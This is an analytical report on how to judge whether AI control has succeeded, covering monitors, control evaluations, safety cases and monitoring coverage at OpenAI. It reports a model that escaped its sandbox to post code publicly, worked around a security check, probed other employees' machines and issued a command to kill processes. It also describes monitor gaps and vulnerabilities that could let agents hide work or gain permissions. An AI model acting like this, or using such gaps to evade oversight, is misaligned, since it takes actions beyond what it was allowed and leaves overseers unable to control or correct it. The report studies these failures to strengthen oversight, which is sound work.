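# Indicators for judging whether the AI control agenda has succeeded

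## What AI control is and what its success would mean

AI control is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are working against the people who built them. It mainly concerns AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code, use a computer and complete tasks with little supervision. The harms range from sabotaged research and stolen copies of a model to takeover, in which AI systems irreversibly seize power from humans. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, claims to have introduced the field. Several of the companies that build the most capable models have since adopted control measures for the agents they use internally.

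No AI takeover has happened, but few people in the field expected one from the models of early 2026. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), the organisers' account of the field's annual conference, reports that speakers in April came close to agreeing that most of the risk lies in the future. The absence of a takeover is therefore weak evidence that control works. Better evidence has to come from what companies do, what their safeguards catch, and how well those safeguards withstand deliberate attack.

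### Why control starts from a hostile model

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* distinguishes two lines of defence that earlier writing often treated as one. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Control means using safeguards that work even if alignment has failed and the system is trying to get past them. With both in place, a hostile model can cause a catastrophe only if both fail. Redwood is concerned about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate.

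Redwood assumes that models are hostile, without claiming that current ones are, because developers have no reliable way to rule it out. A scheming model would behave well whenever it thought it was being watched, so good behaviour in tests is not proof that a model is aligned. It is easier to find out whether a model is able to defeat a given set of safeguards, because people can set up the safeguards and try to defeat them. Similarly, security-conscious companies cannot be sure that no employee has been bribed or blackmailed, so they design their systems to withstand a few compromised employees.

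Reports from the first half of 2026 contained little evidence of scheming in live use. *ControlConf 2026* records that OpenAI had observed no scheming among its internal coding agents, though the company's monitoring did detect other misbehaviour. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) attributes most of the events that Google DeepMind's monitoring flagged to agents misreading instructions or pursuing a user's goal too eagerly.

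The main setting for control is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. In the talk *AI Control*, Google DeepMind researcher Phuong explains why. An agent that does machine-learning research may need access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), large amounts of computing power, and the code that trains or monitors its successors. Someone managing a hundred such agents cannot read every line they write. Staff also tend to gravitate to whichever model is best, so a single misaligned model could make up a large share of a company's AI workforce, which does not happen with human insiders. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said at ControlConf that early models cannot take over the world directly, but that the data centres that run them are a huge source of leverage.

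### Monitors, control evaluations and safety cases

*How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, a summary from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the usual measures. Developers can read an agent's reasoning, require human approval for consequential actions, keep the agent away from sensitive resources, and keep the ability to shut it down.

Much of this depends on monitors, which are systems, usually other AI models, that review an agent's actions and flag suspicious ones. Some monitors review actions afterwards using the agent log, the stored record of an agent's instructions, writing and actions (the record of one session is called a transcript). Others check an action before it takes effect. Shah and Flynn name three quantities to track. Coverage is the share of agent activity that the monitor reviews. Recall, or detection rate, is the share of harmful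 actions in the reviewed activity that the monitor flags. Response time is the time between a harmful action and a person or system acting on it.

The share of agent activity a monitor reviews and the share of harmful actions it flags within that activity mean little separately. Suppose a monitor reviews 90% of agent activity and flags 80% of the harmful actions it reviews. If harmful actions are spread evenly across all activity, the monitor flags 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of them. If a hostile agent does all its damage in the unreviewed 10%, the monitor flags none of it, yet both figures stay the same. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports a further warning from the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song that the whole monitoring arrangement fails if a monitoring model protects another AI instead of flagging it.

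A control evaluation tests whether safeguards hold when a model or a human team tries to get past them. UK AISI describes it as a game in which a blue team sets up monitoring and other protections, while a red team looks for attacks and then instructs or trains a model to carry them out. Evaluators use the results to estimate how likely an unacceptable outcome would be if the real model were hostile and used the best attack found. Redwood counts a caught attack as a win for safety because, it argues, a company that has caught its own model attempting an attack is far more likely to shut the model down than one with only a theoretical worry.

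Redwood's first experiment of this kind, published in December 2023, compared several ways of getting useful work out of an untrusted model. The tasks were programming problems, and the harm to prevent was insecure code. According to Luthien (2026), a start-up that builds control software, a method called trusted editing gave the best balance between safety and usefulness.

A red team's failure is reassuring only if the red team is better at attacking than the model would be. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives two reasons to think it can be. People can try again after a failed attack, while a failed attempt would probably expose the model, and people can use knowledge and tools that the model lacks. Even so, Redwood Research estimates that when an evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the real chance is probably more like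 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself may have failed.

A safety case uses such results as evidence in a structured argument that a given use of a system is acceptably safe. For a weak model, a developer can argue that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in question (an inability argument). A stronger model calls for a control argument, that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to cause the harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* treats a control argument as an inability argument that takes the safeguards into account. Both kinds of argument fail if the model deliberately underperformed during testing.

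Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, offers one standard for "acceptably safe" in *Ten people on the inside*. A developer working to a proper safety case would want less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% if the model tries hard to subvert the safeguards. He thinks developers probably won't hold themselves to this standard.

### The chain from research to lower risk

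The argument for working on control has several links, and each suggests its own indicator.

| Link | What would indicate it |
|---|---|
| Researchers devise cheap safeguards | Control evaluations that report the safety gained and the cost in money, delay and lost usefulness |
| Developers adopt them | Monitoring, tests before internal use and rules for escalation in force inside companies |
| The safeguards cover the dangerous activity | Measured coverage, including coverage of the agents with the most access |
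| They work against a capable adversary | Detection rate and response time under attack by a well-informed red team; attempts caught in live use |
| Catastrophe becomes less likely | No direct measurement, only researchers' estimates of takeover risk with and without control |

Luthien's founders published a similar chain for their own company and gave their confidence in each step. They were fairly sure they could build the software, but had medium confidence that developers would use it, medium-low confidence that control would become established practice, and even less confidence that it would carry over to high-risk settings. A start-up's view of its own prospects is weak evidence, but the declining confidence makes sense because each step requires something the previous one doesn't provide.

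*Ten people on the inside* imagines ten worried employees at a company that otherwise thinks little about misalignment. They have perhaps 3% of its computing budget and almost no political capital. Anything they install that makes a colleague's work harder won't last long, so their safeguards must use few resources and ask almost nothing of anyone else. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that almost no useful measure asks so little of other people. He gave one partial exception, reviewing the work of internal agents after the fact, which would hinder some people but probably not by much. In June 2026, he and Four Flynn described a prototype monitor that does this kind of review and had already gone through a million coding-agent tasks. Low friction therefore seems to help a safeguard get adopted, but one company's choice of what to build first cannot show that more demanding measures will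 follow.

An adopted safeguard may also miss the activity that matters. Phuong gives the example of a rogue deployment, a copy of a model running outside the system that enforces monitoring. A company could review everything its official agents do and never see that copy. Even a monitor that covers all activity may work poorly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes monitoring and intervention as used in nearly all frontier systems, but with varying rigour and vulnerability to adversarial attack.

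Even safeguards that work may fail to lower the overall risk if, as Phuong fears, they encourage developers to deploy models they know are imperfectly aligned. UK AISI's researchers judge that existing approaches would not contain systems far more capable of scheming than humans, and Redwood says much the same. Redwood hopes only that control could make the first very powerful systems safe enough to use, and that those systems could then help reduce the danger from later ones, for instance by speeding up safety research. On that account, control succeeds if it gets developers through a dangerous period and they make progress on reducing the later danger in that time. If the safeguards hold but alignment is no further along at the end, the later danger remains.

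### Adoption, effectiveness and cause

The success of control could mean that developers adopted it, that it works, or that the research led them to adopt it, and any of these can be true without the others being true.

Adoption is the easiest indicator to establish and also the easiest to overstate. *ControlConf 2026* lists monitoring of internal coding agents at OpenAI, sabotage tests in documents from Anthropic and Meta, and three weeks of outside red-teaming at Anthropic. But UK AISI had argued in 2025 that developers were already doing control, since human approval of actions and red-teaming are early versions of it. If the term includes those practices, developers had already adopted control, and we learn very little from finding that they use it. A stricter indicator is whether a company designed and tested its measures on the assumption that the model is trying to defeat them.

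Only a control evaluation, or a real attempt by a model to get around its safeguards, tests whether control works against deliberate evasion. A monitor that flags thousands of ordinary mistakes is useful, but those catches do not show that it can detect a model trying to evade it. An agent that deletes a user's data by mistake, for example, makes no effort to hide the deletion.

Cause is the hardest of the three to establish, because companies had other reasons to act. Google DeepMind's AI Control Roadmap, which Shah and Flynn announced in June 2026, shows how hard it can be to separate those reasons from the control field's influence. The roadmap shares its name and central assumption with the control field, and Shah and Flynn thank Shlegeris and his Redwood colleague Ryan Greenblatt in the announcement. Redwood Research also says that it advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yet Shah and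 Flynn present the threat model as an application of cybersecurity practice. They treat agents as potential insider threats and build on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams consult when defending against human intruders. A security team unfamiliar with research on scheming might have developed much of this on its own once agents started working on company systems.

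Incidents are another rival explanation. A company may want a monitor because its own agent or a competitor's has wiped a database, whether or not it worries about AI takeover. Google DeepMind used what it learned from its million tasks to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, and it gives unintentional data deletion as the example of what the monitor is for. The roadmap as a whole looks more precautionary, since nothing in it is tied to an actual security incident at the company, according to the Miami Herald's *Google DeepMind prepares for risk of AI agents going rogue*.

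Whether AI companies would have adopted control practices anyway matters to anyone deciding what research to fund. In the discussion of *I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, one participant said that pushing on something companies are doing anyway has much less impact. The comment was about alignment research, but it applies equally to control. Companies would encrypt storage, limit access and set alarms for deleted files even if the field didn't exist. The best evidence of its influence would be practices that neither ordinary security nor the last embarrassing incident would have led to, such as training a model to attack the company's own safeguards, or choosing a monitor because it is too weak to scheme.

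### Technique or willingness

The opening talk at ControlConf 2026 put forward the hypothesis that developers' unwillingness to trade capability for safety holds the field back more than any shortage of techniques. Shlegeris was already moving towards this view in February 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that perhaps 40 known measures, none especially hard, would together remove much of the problem. He added that he had sharply lowered his estimate of how many of these measures companies had the time or willingness to adopt. Casper and Mindermann, writing from outside the control field, lend this view some support. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

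Others put more weight on improving the techniques. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave argued that researchers must make safety techniques good enough to become a competitive advantage, so that developers adopt them out of self-interest. He reasoned that frontier developers now span several nations and that everyone is only as safe as the least safe model. The known measures may also work poorly or stop working with the next generation of models, in which case developers' willingness to use them would be of limited use. Fabien Roger, of Anthropic's control team, told Luthien's founders that monitors are bad and that few people are working on them. At ControlConf, Aryan Bhatt warned that many current techniques would become obsolete, or need substantial adaptation, if companies lost the ability to read their models' reasoning.

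The disagreement is partly about how much control techniques burden developers. Developers need almost no goodwill to adopt a technique that barely burdens them, which is why Redwood has put so much effort into finding such techniques. If technique is the bottleneck, the evidence of success would be safeguards that keep passing control evaluations as models improve and that are easy enough to use that even a careless company adopts them. If the bottleneck is willingness, it would be developers accepting burdens they could have avoided, such as a delayed launch, a slower agent, or an outside reviewer with real access, or a law that requires them to accept such burdens.

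The same event can count as evidence for or against the success of AI control. Suppose a company withdraws a valuable new model from its own staff because it does not trust its safeguards to contain the model. Someone who thinks companies lack the will to restrict their models would see this as very strong evidence of success, because the company gave up something it wanted. Someone who thinks companies lack good enough techniques would count it against success, because the safeguards were too weak for the company to keep using the model.

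## Testing before internal use: the model OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI withdrew a new model from its own staff because the model kept working around the company's restrictions. The main account is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry.

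The best-known incident happened during an internal evaluation in which the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models gave up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one found a way out after about an hour and posted its work publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Withdrawing the model therefore could not undo the leak.

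In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check. It told the user what it was doing and wrote the same thing in its reasoning. Because it was open about its actions and was pursuing its assigned task, this wasn't scheming. A model that hid its intentions would probably have been harder to catch.

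In response, OpenAI paused internal access, retrained the model, built new tests and a new monitor, and then restored limited access. It did not say how many staff had used the model or how long the pause lasted. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. The incident therefore happened no later than about 11 May, probably before OpenAI announced the geometry result, and that announcement did not mention any misbehaviour.

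### What OpenAI had tested beforehand

OpenAI says its existing pre-deployment evaluations did not capture these failures. It does not name those evaluations, or say which of them it ran on this model before giving staff access or what result would have led it to withhold access. The model may have passed a full set of tests that looked for other problems, or OpenAI may have run few tests because it planned only a limited trial. OpenAI also says that evaluations designed for shorter tasks may miss what happens over long ones, which fits the first explanation better but doesn't rule out the second.

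The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to how capable a model is. A model at the "High" level needs them before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. A model can persistently ignore instructions without reaching either level, so the framework might not require safeguards for it. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations.

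OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is more relevant because it applies the company's risk assessments to models deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal models that might circumvent oversight. The July account mentions neither framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether this model was one of those cases.

OpenAI monitored the trial, and says that limiting and monitoring the rollout allowed it to find the problems and pause access. This is evidence that monitoring helps and that the company is willing to act on what it finds, but it doesn't show that anyone tested the safeguards against a model determined to get around them before staff were given access to it.

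### A strict definition of the indicator

"Control evaluations before internal deployment" could describe almost any testing a company does before a launch. As an indicator of success for AI control, it should require all of the following:

1. The test comes before internal use, meaning before staff use the model for real work or connect it to systems outside a sealed test environment.
2. The test assumes an adversarial model. A red team looks for the best attack on the safeguards.
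3. The test covers the real deployment setting, including the tools, permissions, session lengths and monitors that staff will use.
4. The test can block the deployment. The company has decided beforehand what result would do so, and someone has the authority to enforce it.

The GitHub incident shows why the adversarial assumption matters. An ordinary evaluation measures how often a model misbehaves on chosen tasks, so its designers have to guess which tasks will bring out the misbehaviour. Hardly anyone would have guessed that a contest's submission rules would override an instruction from staff. A red team wouldn't have needed to. If OpenAI had asked one to get any file out of the sandbox, it would have tested the same barrier that later failed. The model found the gap in only an hour, so a red team using it would have had a fair chance of finding the gap first.

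The real deployment setting matters because a model may behave differently in a test. In *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, OpenAI found that some models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, but they were less reliable for estimating how often a given model would misbehave. OpenAI adds that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, so a company cannot simply reuse last year's test.

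A company can easily claim that a failed test would block internal use of a model, but outsiders would find this hard to verify. The clearest evidence would be a case in which the company withheld a model from staff because it failed a test. Without such a case, the company could publish the threshold before running the test.

### How the model came back

The withdrawn model's return comes closer to meeting the definition than its first release to staff did. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without good reason, including other employees' machines, which it failed to get into. In another, it issued a command that would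 have killed every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

OpenAI ran this test before staff got the model back, and it used sessions from real internal work. It was much weaker as an adversarial test, because the model was repeating its assigned tasks and nobody was searching for the best way past the new monitor. OpenAI had also built its new evaluations from observed failures, and the replayed sessions probably overlapped with those, so good results on them are weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of attack. The company notes that a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfectly reconstructed environments. Without the number of sessions or the share of bad actions caught, readers cannot judge how large the improvement was.

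OpenAI also reports that it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after the model returned. This is reassuring only to the extent that its monitor would have detected one. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. This works well when the user is careful and the alert is clear. OpenAI described the first version as deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less, but the monitor needs to be tested again after each such change.

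### The case for testing first

In January 2025, before this case, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued that models should be tested before internal use. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before public release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. Such a model could do serious harm before the public knew it existed. METR compares developing these models to research on dangerous pathogens, which needs strong security long before anyone uses the results.

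Later that year, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) described the incentives that make the problem worse. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers, so the most valuable use of a new model may be to automate their work. The first company to do this could pull further ahead of its rivals, and it may prefer to keep its best models to itself. The most capable systems would then increasingly run only inside the companies, where tests tied to public release would not apply. The main loss-of-control concern in the paper is that one of these systems is scheming while it does the company's research.

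Stix and colleagues looked at how other industries handle dangerous products before they reach the market, mainly biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. They found recurring requirements for risk evaluations and limits on who may use a product internally. Their main recommendation is that frontier safety policies explicitly cover internal use, with tests for scheming and for control before that use begins. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these policies as protocols that leading developers adopt to keep the risks of their models acceptable. Stix and colleagues also propose tiered access for staff, a team and a separate board to oversee internal deployment, and a system card (a document describing a model and its test results) written before internal deployment. The company would share this card with cleared staff and government agencies but would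 not have to publish it.

The GitHub incident supports the argument that internal use can harm outsiders, although the harm was minor. A day after disclosing it, OpenAI reported that other internal models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the risk to a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

Both incidents also expose a weakness in relying on a single gate just before staff access. The GitHub post and the Hugging Face attack happened during evaluations, which a company might reasonably run before deciding whether to give staff a model, so that gate would have come too late. The sealed environment for the first tests therefore needs its own adversarial test.

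### What OpenAI says about cost and speed

OpenAI's reply to demands for more testing is partly that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and that test conditions never fully match real use. It calls pre-deployment evaluations essential but also favours what it calls iterative deployment, which means giving a few people access, watching closely and pausing if something goes wrong. This is a better argument against relying on tests alone than for giving staff a model before a control evaluation, because a red team can test whether a barrier holds without predicting how the model will behave. Limiting access to a few employees also does little to limit the harm once the model can reach the public internet.

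The more serious objection is that these precautions slow research and use computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face attack, reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from stronger security. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon wrote that it boded well for safety that the company had earlier withdrawn "a well loved system" even though this slowed its own work.

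None of these figures measures the burden of a control evaluation before staff first use a model. The monitoring overhead is ongoing, and the pauses came after things had gone wrong, so some of the disruption they caused might be better attributed to testing too little beforehand. Still, the primer's own account of the race between companies gives the objection some force. If internal models speed up research, losing them for a week could set a company back more than delaying a product by a week.

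OpenAI proposes that all developers accept delays for safety. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said in late 2026 that it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. It called for common standards that would require a company to show that its safeguards were adequate each time its models were about to exceed a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce these standards, and it relies on a measure of capability that OpenAI's own chief scientist admits is hard to compare between companies. Until such standards exist, each company has to decide for itself how much delay it can accept.

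### OpenAI's new gates

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed moving the safety check earlier, to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to documentation that amounts to a safety case, but doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The company was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into formal practice.

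A gate during training would address METR's point that a model can do harm before anyone deploys it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several recommendations that fit a control evaluation. Developers would use partly trained versions of a model to attack the sandboxes and research systems meant to contain it, after analysing whether this was safe. They would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking.

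But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment. Requiring documentation also does not guarantee a good test, since a company could write a long safety document without having a red team attack its safeguards.

OpenAI filled part of this gap on 18 November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from one stage to the next. Such a review could have stopped the long-horizon model from reaching staff in the spring, if the reviewers had asked the right questions.

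The adversarial testing is clearest at the research stage, where OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape their isolation. A model gets far more access once it is deployed internally. Employees can then connect it to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same policy. At that point, OpenAI relies more heavily on alignment, live monitoring and system-level protections. A successful attack on the research sandbox would reveal little about whether those protections hold, so they need a separate adversarial test under the conditions of internal use.

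OpenAI says its advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. It cites the pauses in training and its decision to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that it accepts delay. These are real sacrifices, but a training pause doesn't mean that a model failed its review for internal use, and a company can hold a model back from the public while its employees keep using it.

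### Release tests and the comparison between companies

Much of the public evidence about dangerous behaviour comes from system cards, which developers usually publish when they release a model. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6.2, for example, report tests of whether agents bypass explicit refusals, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Bypassing explicit refusals closely resembles what went wrong with the long-horizon model.

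Such results are useful, but they don't show that the model had to pass a test before staff could use it. Staff may have been using the model for weeks before the company ran the tests, and the date of a system card shows only when the company published it. The tests also measure the model's behaviour, not the safeguards. The same caution applies to the sabotage tests that *ControlConf 2026* found in documents from Anthropic and Meta. Sabotage is the right risk to test for, but a sabotage test reported at release counts towards this indicator only if the company shows that it ran the test before internal use and would have acted on a bad result.

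The table applies the strict definition to five developers. "Undisclosed" means that the company's own account of the case omits the point. "Not established" means that none of the works cited so far settles the point, not that the company runs no such test.

| Developer | Before internal use | Adversarial model | Real deployment setting | Can block internal use | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
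| OpenAI: long-horizon model, first access | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Account of the failures, without the earlier tests |
| OpenAI: same model, return to staff | Yes, before access resumed | Weak: replays of past misbehaviour | Partly: a small set of reconstructed sessions | Access stayed paused until testing; pass mark undisclosed | Summary without figures |
| OpenAI: policy of November 2026 | Yes, a safety review | Yes for research systems; not established for internal deployment | Not established | Yes, on paper | Policy published |
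| Anthropic | Not established | Partly: sabotage tests and outside red-teaming | Not established | Not established | Sabotage tests published |
| Google DeepMind | Not established | Yes, as the premise of its control plan | Partly: a prototype monitor reviewed real coding tasks | Not established | Plan published |
| Meta | Not established | Partly: sabotage tests | Not established | Not established | Sabotage tests published |
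| xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

OpenAI has the fullest entries largely because it had to explain a public failure. That doesn't justify ranking OpenAI first, or ranking xAI last because its row is empty. A company with better tests and no embarrassing incident might publish less. A decision to slow down also isn't necessarily a gate. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any security incidents, and the delay does not show that a model failed a test.

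System cards are also limited because a model that is never released may never get one. The long-horizon model was still unreleased when OpenAI described its failures. According to Transformer, no law required OpenAI to withdraw it, and California lets developers file their reports on internal risk privately. The internal system card that Stix and colleagues propose would help even if the public saw only part of it. A company could publish the dates when the red team finished and when staff first got access, and say whether the test had a pass mark. This information would settle two of the four points in the table without helping an attacker.

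## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents: stated and measured coverage

OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring once its staff start using a model, so it matters a lot how much of the models' activity the monitors review. OpenAI published a figure for this coverage in March 2026, two outside organisations made their own estimates over the summer, and OpenAI described a much wider system in October. These accounts use different measures, so it is hard to tell whether coverage improved over the year.

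### What OpenAI said in March

Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic was outside OpenAI's monitoring. The system reviewed sessions within 30 minutes after they ended and passed suspicious ones to people. By March it had run for five months and reviewed tens of millions of trajectories (full sequences of an agent's steps on a task).

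If the figure of less than 0.1% refers to trajectories, which is unclear from Tarre's account, tens of thousands of them may have gone unmonitored. By comparison, about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert over the five months, and many of those came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system.

The unmonitored traffic came mainly from bespoke or local setups, where staff ran agents in some non-standard way, so it was not a random sample. It may have included some of the more unusual work, because people often build a custom setup when the standard one doesn't allow what they want to do.

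The figure also covered only coding agents. Models act in other settings inside the company, including training runs and evaluations, and a company could monitor nearly every coding session without monitoring those.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. This made them embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

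According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, the reviewers wanted to estimate how much of OpenAI's agent activity was monitored and to find out whether agents could in principle disable the monitoring system or get around it. The review was also a pilot for giving outsiders this kind of access.

The reviewers produced two estimates of coverage. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports the better-known one, that about 10% of the traffic OpenAI meant to monitor from Codex, its coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. CNA reports the other, that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as strong was eligible for monitoring.

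They also found several vulnerabilities. Some could in principle have let an agent keep part of its work from being reviewed, and another could have let a Codex agent act with more permissions than intended. The findings don't show whether any agent exploited these vulnerabilities. They still matter for control because, as Tarre notes, internal coding agents can read some of the code and documentation behind the safeguards. This makes a reviewer who searches the same material for weaknesses a reasonable stand-in for a hostile agent. Two people working for three weeks probably did not find every vulnerability.

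Before the reviewers published a summary on 22 October, OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in production. METR and Redwood said they had not verified this. A week later METR corrected its notice. According to Diario TI, OpenAI now said it had fixed most of the vulnerabilities and was still working on one. The correction is minor, but it shows why a company's statement that it has fixed a flaw is weaker evidence than a second test.

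### Whether the figures can be compared

On 29 October, OpenAI described which models and work its expanded monitoring system covered. Diario TI reports that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was by then monitoring every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which a model can use tools. It was also monitoring all internal Codex traffic and most of the work done by models it considered more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

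| Account | Coverage reported | Activity included | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | Less than 0.1% outside monitoring | Internal coding-agent traffic | As of March, after five months of operation |
| METR and Redwood | About 10% possibly unreviewed | Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor | May to July |
| METR and Redwood | 6% to 25% not eligible for monitoring | Internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 | On or before 21 July |
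| OpenAI, October | "All" or "most", by category | Training, evaluations, tool use and Codex, depending on the model | As of 29 October |

The 0.1% and the 10% measure different things, so they don't show that the unmonitored share grew a hundredfold in a few months. OpenAI's March figure of 0.1% describes traffic from setups that its monitoring did not reach. The reviewers' 10% is traffic that OpenAI intended to monitor, some of which may have gone unreviewed because of a fault. Both figures could be correct, because a company could connect 99.9% of its coding sessions to a monitor and still fail to review a tenth of what happens in them.

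The periods also don't overlap, so the fault may have appeared after March. It may instead have existed in March without OpenAI knowing, in which case the true coverage was lower than the company believed. The published accounts don't establish which happened, but they show that a company can be wrong about its own coverage, since OpenAI was running a monitor that it meant to apply to this traffic.

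The reviewers' two estimates are easier to combine, because traffic has to be eligible for monitoring before a monitor can review it. If the 10% loss applied equally to all eligible traffic, the monitors would have reviewed between 0.75 × 0.9 and 0.94 × 0.9 of the total, or about 68% to 85%. The reviewers did not report this range, which extends an estimate for Codex to every internal agent running on the stronger models. Other agents may have lost more or less traffic. Still, the range suggests that overall coverage in early summer could have been well below the 90% implied by the 10% loss alone.

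The October account is much broader than the March one, and it fills a serious gap by including evaluations. But it gives no percentage to compare with the earlier ones. It also relies on OpenAI's description of what it monitors, and that kind of description proved unreliable for Codex between May and July. "All internal Codex traffic" could again mean only the traffic that OpenAI intends to monitor.

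The word "monitored" can also mean different amounts of scrutiny. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a layered system in which more thorough reviews follow simpler checks. If a company counts activity as monitored after the simplest check, it can report full coverage even if only a small part of that activity is reviewed thoroughly. For a coverage figure to be useful, the company would therefore need to state which level of review it refers to.

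METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system only as it stood up to 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. Diario TI (2026), which compares three developers up to 30 October, lists no other published outside review of OpenAI's monitoring. The evidence that coverage improved after July therefore comes from OpenAI alone, though the improvement is plausible given how much the company says it changed. Repeating the summer's measurements on the expanded system, with the same denominators, would give the best comparison.

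### How much harm a given coverage stops

The earlier example multiplied coverage by detection rate. With response included, the share of harmful actions that a monitoring system stops is the product of three quantities:

share stopped = coverage × detection rate × share answered in time

The last term is the share of flagged harmful actions that a person or an automatic system responds to before the harm is done. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's monitors detect 80% of the harmful actions they review and the company responds to 90% of those in time. With coverage of 99.9%, the system stops 0.999 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 72%, of harmful actions. With coverage of 90%, it stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%.

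Losing a tenth of the coverage lowers the product of coverage and detection rate by only seven percentage points, while a drop in the detection rate from 80% to 70% would lower it by nine. A company that relied on this figure might reasonably improve detection first and leave the coverage gap for later.

That would be a mistake if harmful actions were more common in the unmonitored activity, because the formula assumes they are equally common everywhere. Replacing coverage with the share of harmful actions that occur in monitored activity removes this assumption. If coverage is *c*, and harmful actions are *k* times as frequent in unmonitored activity as in monitored activity, that share is *c* / (*c* + *k*(1 − *c*)). The table uses the same detection and response figures as before.

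| Harmful actions in unmonitored activity | Share stopped at 99.9% coverage | Share stopped at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| As common as in monitored activity | 72% | 65% |
| 10 times as common | 71% | 34% |
| 100 times as common | 65% | 6% |
| All harmful actions are there | 0% | 0% |

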